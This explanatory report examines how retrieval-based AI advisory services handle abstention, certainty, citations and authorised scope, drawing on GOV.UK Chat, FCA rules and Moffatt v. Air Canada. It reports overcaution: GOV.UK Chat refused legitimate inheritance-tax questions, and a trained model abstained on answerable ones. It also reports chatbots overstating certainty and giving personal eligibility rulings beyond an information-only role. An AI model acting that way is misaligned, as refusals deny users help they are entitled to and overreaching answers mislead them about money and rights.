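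Training a model to abstain on unanswerable questions can also make it abstain on answerable ones. In the *Minecraft* benchmark, Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained this way, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Poor retrieval can also keep a model from answering. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, reports that a model given five retrieved abstracts ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions. With no documents, it attempted answers and got some of them right.

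Joren and colleagues combined a sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence to predict which answers would be wrong. The system then declined to answer when the predicted chance of a correct answer fell below a chosen threshold. Among the questions it still answered, the share of correct answers was up to 2% to 10% higher than with confidence alone, depending on the model and dataset. In one combination of model and dataset, the sufficiency label gave no improvement. The method is useful to operators because they can adjust the threshold. A service giving appeal deadlines can require much more certainty than one giving opening hours, as the inequality with k suggests.

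The sufficiency checker in that system could read only a short text at a time, so the researchers split the context into 1,600-token pieces and counted the whole context as sufficient if any one piece was. This is a weakness for advice, because a piece containing the 30-day rule would pass regardless of what the next piece said about federal agencies.

Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, propose checking the answer instead. In their task, "answering with faithfulness", a system writes an answer and predicts whether the retrieved passages support it. If the system predicts that they don't, the application can, for example, search again or pass the question to a person. They score systems with versions of precision and recall. Roughly, precision is the share of answers marked faithful that really are, and recall is the share of faithful answers that the system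 both gives and marks as faithful. A system that declines everything would do badly on recall. They report that better scores lead to better results in the applications that use these systems.

For the court's assistant, such a check should catch "You have 60 days" when no retrieved page gives a deadline. It would still pass "You have 30 days" when that comes from the truncated page. It might also block a sensible warning labelled as background, unless the operator handles background separately from claims about the documents.

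A refusal is more useful to the user if it is specific. The system in *PassiveQA* (2026) gives the reason for each refusal, and distinguishes topics that are missing from the collection from those that the collection covers without the needed detail. The court's assistant could say: "These pages explain how to file an appeal, but they don't give the deadline for cases against a federal agency. You can look for it in Rule 4(a)(1)(B)." It could still answer the parts of the question that its pages cover, such as the fee.

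## Answers more certain than their sources

An answer can stay within its source documents and include every exception, but still overstate how certain an outcome is. Rule 4(a)(5) allows the court to extend a missed appeal deadline but does not require it to. If the court's assistant tells someone who missed the deadline that the court will extend it, they may put little effort into explaining the delay, even though the court's decision depends on that explanation.

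### Three meanings of certainty

"Certain" can describe the evidence behind a statement, the wording of the statement, or the probability that the model has got it right.

Medical reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate evidence on risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency between studies, indirectness and publication bias. The system also matches wording to the certainty of the evidence. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of systematic reviews, gives the standard phrases. A treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, the effects are "very uncertain".

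Suppose a guidance page on a exercise programme reads "The programme may reduce the risk of falls in adults over 65", and that the reviewers chose "may" because the evidence had low certainty. The three kinds of certainty can then come apart:

- The answer is "The programme reduces the risk of falls." The wording is now stronger than the evidence. Deleting "may" moves the claim from low certainty to high, skipping moderate. (The answer also drops the age limit, which is a separate fault.)
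- The answer repeats the page's sentence exactly. The evidence is weak, but the model is very likely to be right, because all it claims is that the programme may work.
- The page reads "reduces", on strong evidence, but it concerns a different programme with a similar name. The answer "The programme reduces the risk of falls" matches the evidence on the page, but it has a poor chance of being right for this user.

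In a legal rule, "may" often gives someone discretion rather than expressing uncertainty about evidence. Rule 4(a)(5) clearly leaves the decision to the court, so an answer that changes "may" to "will" misstates the user's prospects.

Even an answer that matches its source's wording can still be too certain, because the source may overstate its own results. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in science, found that the claims it examined mostly used confident language and seldom expressed uncertainty.

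### Summaries broader than the study

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (*Royal Society Open Science*, 2025), Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether models' summaries state research findings more broadly than the original papers do. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The study began in January 2024 with four models and added six newer ones in March 2025.

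Two researchers coded whether each text contained a "generalised" conclusion, meaning one that described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and largely agreed.

One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and it described the drug as safe when the abstract's conclusion had not.

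Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% had a generalised conclusion. The summaries had them at these rates:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
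| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The paper's headline range of 26% to 73%, for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, is the increase over the abstracts' own 20%.

Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the study, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that models can broaden a conclusion without treating the change as an inaccuracy. That would explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it increased overgeneralisation.

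The researchers compared expert summaries of 100 medical articles, taken from *NEJM Journal Watch*, with summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This is a ratio of odds, so the percentage of summaries with such a conclusion was less than 4.85 times as high for the models. If it was 30% for the experts, for example, it would be about 68% for the models. *Journal Watch* writers are specialists writing for specialists, and university press officers might have generalised more often than they did.

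Peters and Chin-Yee used strict coding rules. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and a summary counted as broader because it used the present tense, saying coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The present tense may be justified, since someone asking about coffee wants to know what it does now. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were warranted, and many of those conclusions still contained hedges such as "may". The rates therefore show how often models broadened a claim, but not how often they misled anyone.

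The study also gave models the text to summarise, so it did not test retrieval. A RAG system does something similar in its last step, but it works from fragments and answers a user's question. Someone who asks "Should I take this drug?" is seeking a recommendation more directly than someone who asks for a summary, so the problem could well be worse in advisory use.

### Certainty in 2026 models

There seems to be no direct replication on 2026 models. The closest study, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured how expressed certainty changed when models rewrote single sentences. In one example, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and a small model's paraphrase stated it as the cause.

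The sentences came from 397 scientific findings and from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini compared each original with its rewrite, without labels showing which was which, and picked the one that expressed more certainty. When 129 people rated 240 of the pairs, their agreement was low, but the model matched the average of their ratings better than a typical individual did.

These results are for the largest model tested from each of three companies, on the science findings rewritten as news and the radiology sentences paraphrased. The "less certain" figures come from subtracting the increases from all changes.

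| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Belem and colleagues conclude that most models inflate certainty more often than they reduce it. On news, GPT-5.4 reduced certainty more often than it inflated it. On radiology, which is closer to advice, all three models mostly inflated certainty, but half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they contained a hedge, which left more room for inflation.

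The errors can also accumulate. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased a radiology sentence, the result was more certain than the original in 20% of cases. After it had paraphrased its own output five times, the figure was 40%. This matters for RAG systems that summarise or compress passages before the model answers, because each rewrite can drop a qualifier such as "possibly".

The two studies found different effects of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at temperature 0 and recommend it for high-stakes tasks. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased changes in certainty by 9% to 20%, mostly towards more certainty. Both results may be right, because the studies measured different things in different models. But an operator can't assume that a low temperature will preserve hedges.

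Specific instructions look more promising than a general request for accuracy. For the scientific findings, Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve the original certainty. Together, these instructions cut the share of paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged across five models. Only the instruction about certainty removed the tendency to overstate it. Even then, about four in ten rewrites were more or less certain than the original, so a user could still receive an answer that had lost its hedge.

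### Grading claims about policy reports

A model that cannot tell a supported claim from an overstated one will have trouble checking its own answer. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues tested this ability in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026. They had systems sort claims about research reports into six categories of truthfulness instead of marking them true or false. The baseline systems chose the right category 48% to 54% of the time.

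Four of the six categories are unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions. The other two are presumably claims the report states outright and claims it contradicts. To see why the distinctions matter, suppose a report found that a tutoring scheme improved maths scores but had no clear effect on reading. The scheme cost $400 per pupil for 1,000 pupils, and teachers were divided on whether to expand it.

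- "The scheme improved attendance" is unsupported, because the report doesn't discuss attendance.
- "The scheme improved maths and reading" is partly inaccurate.
- "The scheme cost $400,000" is an inference, and a sound one.
- "Teachers want the scheme expanded" presents one side of a disagreement as the view of all.

A grader limited to true and false would have to choose one of them for the claim about maths and reading, and either label would hide what is wrong with it.

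Exact matching penalises a system equally for labelling a sound inference as an explicit statement and for accepting a false claim, though the first mistake would rarely hurt a user. The 48% to 54% range is therefore not a rate of misleading answers. The model being graded also has to judge how a finished claim relates to the text, whereas a model writing an answer chooses its own claims and can stay close to the source's words. So a model that grades claims poorly might still write careful answers, and one that grades them well might write careless answers if nothing makes it check them. The result is more directly relevant to services that use one model to check another's answers.

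Fine-grained grading is hard outside policy reports too. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that 15 models did poorly, even with web search, at predicting which of six ratings PolitiFact's fact-checkers had given each of more than 6,000 claims. Careful people could disagree about some of those ratings because they are matters of degree, and the same may be true of some of RAND's.

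### Confidence when passages conflict

A model's stated confidence could warn users about a doubtful answer, but only if it is calibrated, meaning that the model is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested this with retrieval on four small open models. The models answered general-knowledge questions from three retrieved passages and gave a confidence from 0% to 100%. The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

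ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total, and the other two terms are the group's share of correct answers and its average confidence. If every answer came with 90% confidence and half were right, the error would be 0.4. Averaged across four sets of questions, the error ranged from 0.41 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Confidence also distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 55% to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

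Liu and colleagues then varied the passages for two of the models, always including one with the correct answer and adding two others. When the added passages were irrelevant, or related but unhelpful, average confidence rose. When both supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone, but the calibration error rose by about a third.

This is only partial evidence on whether retrieval makes models more certain when the passages don't settle the question, because the correct passage was always included. The case with conflicting passages comes closest to testing this. Having one passage for an answer and two against it is a good reason to be less certain, but these models were no less certain. Whether the same holds for the leading models of late 2026 is an open question.

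Training on about 2,000 examples improved calibration. But under the training rules, the model falls back on its general knowledge when passages conflict or don't help. A service that promises to answer from its documents would have to replace that rule, probably with one requiring the model to report the conflict.

### Citations and trust

Few users seem to read the sources, which could help them correct for overstated answers. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT in March 2024 and rate each answer's trustworthiness from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five, but some of those who saw citations got links picked at random from other people's questions. Participants could see where a link led by moving the mouse over it, and they did this for 9.8% of the answers with links.

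People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the detailed results are more mixed. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. When they had checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations, so people can notice bad citations when they look.

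*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a larger, preregistered experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants saw text from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Reference links increased trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect was larger for people with less education, which should worry public services in particular.

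*Search Arena* (2025) found a similar pattern in votes on a platform where users compare answers from search-based models. Citations raised an answer's appeal almost equally whether they supported a claim or were irrelevant to it (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Some of the irrelevant citations accompanied claims that differed subtly from the source, so an overstated claim with a link may appeal to users almost as much as an accurate one.

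Some audiences behave differently. In *SciArena* (2025), where people compare answers about scientific literature, users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed votes from the same platform and found that people preferred fewer but more diverse citations. These users are probably more used to reading references than someone asking about a benefit or a drug, so the less encouraging results are the safer guide for an advisory service.

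### Whether hedges make answers less useful

A user deciding whether to take a drug may get little help from an answer full of "may" and "might". Li and Aral's experiment seems to give this objection only limited support. They coloured parts of the answers to show how confident the model was, and report that this made people less willing to trust and share the answers, whether the confidence was high or low. But the version meant to show high confidence also contained low-confidence highlights, so it can't show how people react to high confidence alone. Less trust is also the right reaction to a doubtful answer. And the colouring showed readers where there was doubt without explaining what the doubt was.

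Blanket disclaimers have the same weakness. If "AI can make mistakes" appears under every answer, it is as likely to accompany strong evidence as weak:

P(disclaimer | weak evidence) / P(disclaimer | strong evidence) = 1

It therefore gives the user no reason to trust one answer less than another. A hedge taken from the source does, because it varies with the evidence. The GRADE wording in *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization*, a review of monitoring patients at home, also separates certainty from the size of an effect. A patient who reads that one treatment "probably reduces" their risk slightly and that another "may reduce" it by more can choose between a likelier benefit and a larger one. Without the hedges, the second treatment would look clearly better.

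Readers may not know what "may" means on this scale. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpret broad scientific claims differently, so a service shouldn't assume its users read hedges as the reviewers meant them. It can give the reason for the uncertainty instead: "In a few small trials, people over 65 who followed the programme had fewer falls, but larger trials could show less benefit." This is longer than "may reduce", but it tells the user who was in the trials and why the result could change.

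A vague hedge can also leave the reason for the doubt unclear. "The programme may reduce falls" could mean that the trials were inconclusive or that the assistant found only part of the guidance. The assistant should say which, because a user can open the full page to read the missing guidance but can't do much about inconclusive trials except weigh the odds.

Adding hedges that the source doesn't support is also an error. "You probably have 60 days" is a poor answer for someone who lost a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the rule is settled and "probably" suggests a doubt they can't resolve. If the assistant doesn't know who the other party was, it should say that the deadline depends on that instead of adding "probably".

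## What a service is authorised to answer

A service may lack permission to give an answer even when the answer reproduces its source exactly, with every condition and hedge. For example, the court's assistant may be able to work out a deadline that its operator forbids it to calculate. A service's authorised scope consists of the approved sources it may answer from, the subjects it may discuss, and the role it may take. That role may be limited to giving general information or extend to recommending what a particular person should do.

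### Sources, subjects and role

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, has a narrow set of approved sources. According to *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, the chatbot draws on the guidance that the tax authority, HMRC, publishes for the public, but not on the manuals HMRC produces for its own staff. If someone asked about giving a house to a relative, an answer quoting the right paragraph of the capital gains manual would be true and come from an official source, but it would still be outside the chatbot's scope. An operator could have good reason to exclude staff manuals, because they are written for readers who know which cases a paragraph covers.

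A service can also use an approved source to answer a question on a subject it isn't authorised to cover. For example, a charity limits its assistant to housing, but the assistant's collection includes a government page for tenants that also mentions the right to work. A tenant asks whether their visa allows a second job, and the assistant quotes the page correctly. The charity may have excluded visas because it has nobody who can check answers about them or take over the case if there is a problem.

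A service's permitted role limits what its answers can do for the person asking. "People can usually take a quarter of their pension tax-free" is general information, but "You should take yours now and pay off the mortgage" is a personal recommendation. A service with an information role may not give that recommendation, even if it is excellent advice and every fact in it has a citation.

Some answers fall between the two because they apply a rule to someone's facts without recommending anything, such as "You qualify" or "You don't need to pay". Operators can easily overlook this kind of answer. Court clerks' offices rule out one example when they forbid staff to calculate a deadline. A service that tells its model only to avoid "advice" leaves the model to classify "You qualify" as advice or not.

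### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, launched GOV.UK Chat in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. It had made the service available to app users without publicity on 26 March. By the launch, according to the agency's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

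The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) described the system in a public record in October 2025, when the model was Claude Sonnet 4. As DSIT explains, software filters more than 700,000 GOV.UK pages down to about 100,000, mainly to remove personal data but also to exclude material unsuitable for a chatbot. It then divides these into roughly 700,000 chunks. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds detail on what happens to a question:

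1. A language model sorts the question by intent, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK content can answer, and chooses a type of response.
2. A guardrail, meaning an automatic check that can stop the process, blocks inappropriate questions before the system generates an answer.
3. The system retrieves chunks, and the model writes an answer under instructions to use only GOV.UK guidance. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model can give a partial answer.
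4. Another guardrail examines the draft. A language model looks for advice and for problems of tone or quality, and the user sees the draft only if it passes.

*About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official help page for users, says that the tool "only uses GOV.UK guidance to answer questions". DSIT's record makes the more careful claim that the system asks the model to ignore its training data, which the model may not always do.

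The official descriptions of the chatbot's role are harder to reconcile. At the launch, the agency stated that the chatbot does not attempt to provide advice. But DSIT promises "personalised answers" in its record, and the government's press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, suggests asking "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" General information can answer the first half of that question, but the second half depends on the person's age, income and household. According to the press release, the chatbot links to tools such as a benefits eligibility checker. This is a sensible way to handle the second half, because a checker collects the facts needed to apply the rule, but it works only if the chatbot doesn't answer "would I get it?" itself.

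The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the app. Some people in the website pilot received no answer because of how they had worded their question, so the agency had the chatbot ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous.

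Measured accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in March 2026. The agency credits both its own data scientists and better models, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. The 90% figure would not distinguish an answer that left out a detail about opening hours from one that left out the income limit that decides the case.

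The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to those answers, then out of every 100 such questions it answers about 79 accurately, gives flawed answers to 9 and leaves 12 unanswered. This is a good result for a service that covers topics from visas to driving licences, but some of the nine flawed answers will concern large sums of money.

### An answer without its threshold

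When the chatbot launched, *The Times* reported criticism from Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer. Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026) describes in detail one exchange from that report, about tax-free childcare, a government contribution to parents' childcare costs. The question was what would happen to someone's eligibility if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

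The scheme does have a limit. Parents lose the support if they expect their adjusted net income for the tax year to be over £100,000. Adjusted net income is a person's total taxable income minus certain reliefs, such as those for pension contributions and gifts to charity. If the £99,000 was a salary, then after the rise

adjusted net income = £100,000 + other taxable income − reliefs

The person therefore stays eligible as long as their other taxable income is no greater than their reliefs. If they have neither, their income is exactly £100,000, which is not over the limit, so the chatbot's conclusion would be right even though its reason was wrong. If they had £50 of taxable bank interest and no reliefs, they would lose the support.

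The guidance states a general rule about adjusted net income. The chatbot told the parent "you remain eligible" by treating the figure in their question as their adjusted net income, without saying so. The parent therefore received what looked like a decision on their own case. The chatbot could instead have asked about other income and pension contributions, or it could have given only general information: "The limit is £100,000 of adjusted net income, which includes interest and rent but not pension contributions that qualify for relief. A £1,000 rise could take you over it, so work out that figure first." This general answer would have been more useful to the parent and stayed within the chatbot's role.

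Large sums can be at stake. AJ Bell's *Beat the £100,000 tax trap* gives the example of a parent of two who earns £99,000 and gets a £2,000 bonus. The bonus costs them £27,880, made up of £4,000 of tax-free childcare, £22,880 of funded childcare hours and £1,000 in tax on the bonus. AJ Bell sells pensions, which are one way to get back under the £100,000 limit, and it chose a family that uses both childcare schemes heavily. A family with one child at school would lose much less.

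Horton (2026) writes in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* that *The Times* also reported incorrect guidance on capital gains tax. DSIT rejected the criticism and told National Technology News that the chatbot had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). This could defend the chatbot's conclusion on the childcare question, but not the reason it reportedly gave, because a parent who believes there is no relevant limit will not check whether they are over it.

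An independent test found a similar error. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from a group that works on tax for people with low incomes, describes questions put to the chatbot in May. In one, someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment. The answer began with an unqualified no. But the charge applies when total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so another £2,001 of taxable income would change the answer. Here too, the chatbot treated the figure the user gave as the one the rule uses. The answer later suggested checking the threshold, but someone who got the "no" they were hoping for might not read that far.

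When asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot replied that no capital gains tax would arise. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so there may be tax to pay. The chatbot handled a question about £5,000 of bank interest well. It gave the threshold for registering for a tax return and noted that other factors could matter. LITRG suspected that accuracy on tax was below 90%, though its sample was small.

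The consumer organisation Which? found that a chatbot's answer about tax on rental income covered the basics but didn't explain that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. It also left out new digital reporting rules for landlords who earn over £50,000. When the tester asked about those rules directly, the chatbot gave the thresholds and dates, so its approved sources did cover them.

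### Guidance and regulated advice

In British finance, whether a service is legal can depend on whether it gives information or a recommendation. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. A firm needs the FCA's authorisation to give it. Guidance provides information or narrows down the options without making a personal recommendation. About 9% of consumers get traditional regulated advice, so most people get either guidance or no help.

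The FCA has created an intermediate category, targeted support, for pensions and investments. Its board confirmed the final rules on 26 February 2026, with effect expected from 6 April. As the FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review* explains, a firm with the new permission can make suggestions to groups of customers with common characteristics. It could, for example, suggest investing through an ISA, a tax-free account, to people who hold more cash than they need. A service could respond to such a person in three ways:

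- Guidance: "Inflation can reduce the value of cash savings. A stocks and shares ISA is one way to invest."
- Targeted support: "We suggest that people with cash savings like yours consider investing some of it in an ISA."
- Regulated advice: "Put £15,000 into this fund, because you have no debts and won't need the money for ten years."

The facts about ISAs in all three could come from the same web page, so checking them against that page won't show which permission the service needs.

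The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots unregulated because their makers did not set them up to help people with financial decisions. According to its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a tool that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's remit. So a pension company's RAG assistant may need authorisation to give an answer that ChatGPT can give without it.

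On 24 July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or would consider them. It found that 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from official schemes if AI advice went wrong.

Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's position in the trade publication *Professional Adviser*. For Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the conclusion that users of these tools are not receiving regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny", and he tested it by asking several widely available models for financial advice. An argument for his side can start from the law as Mills describes it:

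1. The FCA regulates activities, whatever technology a firm uses to carry them out.
2. Making personal recommendations about investments is a regulated activity if a firm does it "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes.
3. People tell general-purpose chatbots about their savings and plans, and the chatbots recommend what to do.
4. The companies behind the chatbots run them continuously and for profit.
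5. So these companies are carrying out a regulated activity.

The FCA can resist the last step by replying that the companies' business is supplying a general tool, which users then use for investment advice. Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* reports that FCA official David Geale told a House of Lords committee that the regulator can't impose requirements on AI firms that "aren't necessarily doing it by way of regulated business". He added that Parliament decides what the FCA regulates.

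This reply is reasonable for a tool that people occasionally ask about pensions, but it becomes less convincing as more people use such tools as advisers. In the consumer research for Mills's report, around 26% trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice. The reply also makes the need for authorisation depend on what the tool is for, which fits awkwardly with a system meant to look at what firms do. However, if authorisation were required, the companies might make their models refuse financial questions, and most of the people affected would have no adviser to turn to.

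Financial advisers have an interest in the outcome. Their professional body, the Personal Finance Society, says it wants the FCA to act against AI providers that go beyond guidance into advice, and to police promotions that present AI guidance as advice. Regulated firms also complained to Mills that they are not allowed to offer the personal support that unregulated chatbots already provide.

Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose models within three to six months of the July 2026 report. The review would examine how people use these tools for their finances, and how the "by way of business" test and the line between advice and guidance apply to conversations. The FCA could then change its guidance, recommend new legal boundaries to the government or leave things as they are. In the meantime, a company that builds a RAG service for pension questions can't rely on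 the exemption for general-purpose tools, and labelling its answers "guidance" won't help much if they tell people what to do.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's bad information is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which stated that the policy did not apply after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied for the reduction afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

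The chatbot's answer linked to a source that contradicted it, which is a familiar defect, although nothing in the decision shows that the chatbot used RAG. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

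Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Any operator of a RAG service might similarly argue that the user could have clicked on the citation. Rivers rejected that defence, though his ruling doesn't bind other courts.

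British taxpayers would probably have less success with a similar claim. According to Which?, wrong advice from HMRC may bind it only if the taxpayer reasonably relied on the advice and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Which? thinks a mistake by GOV.UK Chat is unlikely to get anyone out of a penalty, because the chatbot carries repeated warnings to check its answers against the linked pages. Yet the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users of an early version dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK brand. The warnings may therefore protect the government more than they prompt people to check the answers.

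In medicine, a service can break the law by giving advice without a licence, even if the advice is good. California requires a licence to practise medicine regardless of the quality of the treatment, and a lawsuit there from September 2026 concerns alleged unlicensed medical advice.

### Keeping a service within its scope

GOV.UK Chat uses all the methods below to enforce scope, but none of them stopped the childcare answer. The explanations in the last column are inferences from the published design.

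| Method | What it controls | Why the childcare answer could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted collection | Which documents the system can retrieve | Childcare is a covered subject, and official guidance gives the limit |
| Instructions to the model | How the model writes | An order to use only the guidance doesn't make the model ask for missing facts |
| Classifier for questions | Which questions get an answer | A question about eligibility looks like an ordinary request for information |
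| Review of drafts | Which answers reach the user | The draft applies a rule but recommends nothing, so it may not look like advice |

A restricted collection is the most dependable of these controls for limiting sources, because the system can't retrieve a page that isn't in it. But it doesn't limit the service's role, since a model can still turn an approved page into a personal recommendation. Instructions cover sources, subjects and role, and are easy to change, but the model may not follow them. A classifier processes only the question, so it can't determine whether the answer will be a general explanation or a judgement on the user's case. A reviewer can check the draft, but only for the problems its operator specifies.

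For advisory services, a reviewing model should also check whether the conclusion depends on a fact that the user hasn't given. "You remain eligible" and "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" both depend on such facts. A service with a narrow subject can also list the facts that each rule requires, as an eligibility calculator does. This would be much harder for GOV.UK Chat, whose developers avoid fixes for particular questions because every change has to work across all of the government's guidance.

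During the pilots, the guardrails stopped all 508 attempts by users to trick GOV.UK Chat into inappropriate responses. This result covers only deliberate attacks, not questions asked in good faith, such as the parent's about a pay rise.

Stricter checks also block legitimate questions. The tester from Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and got only "I cannot give advice" or "I can't answer that". On the next attempt, the chatbot said the response didn't meet its content guidelines, which suggests that the system had written an answer and the review had blocked it. Rewording the question to ask about reducing the estate's value didn't help. GOV.UK publishes general rules on inheritance tax, including how gifts made more than seven years before death are treated, and the chatbot could have explained them without recommending anything.

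The same chatbot that wouldn't explain these rules told a pensioner that they owed nothing. Two examples can't establish how it decides which questions to answer, but they fit a system that reacts to the wording of a question. "Do I need to give it back?" requires more knowledge of the person's circumstances than "How do I reduce my tax?", but it sounds like a request for a fact rather than for advice.

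Even an accurate classifier can wrongly refuse many questions if few are out of scope. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions ask for advice, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other 950. It correctly refuses 45 questions and wrongly refuses about 48, so more than half of its refusals are mistakes. If a second check with the same error rates reviews the draft answers, and its errors are independent of the classifier's, it catches four or five of the remaining five requests for advice but also blocks about 45 more legitimate answers. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm each unauthorised answer would do and on what the person does after a refusal.

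A service can avoid refusing outright by giving the general rule and stating which facts would decide the case, or by passing the person to someone who can look at those facts. The Government Digital Service found that some people wanted an adviser with access to their personal information, and it is working on transferring users to departments' customer support. Bearing & Course Advisory argues that a fair comparison between a chatbot and a human official should also allow for these options, because the official can ask questions, consult records and refer the case to a colleague.

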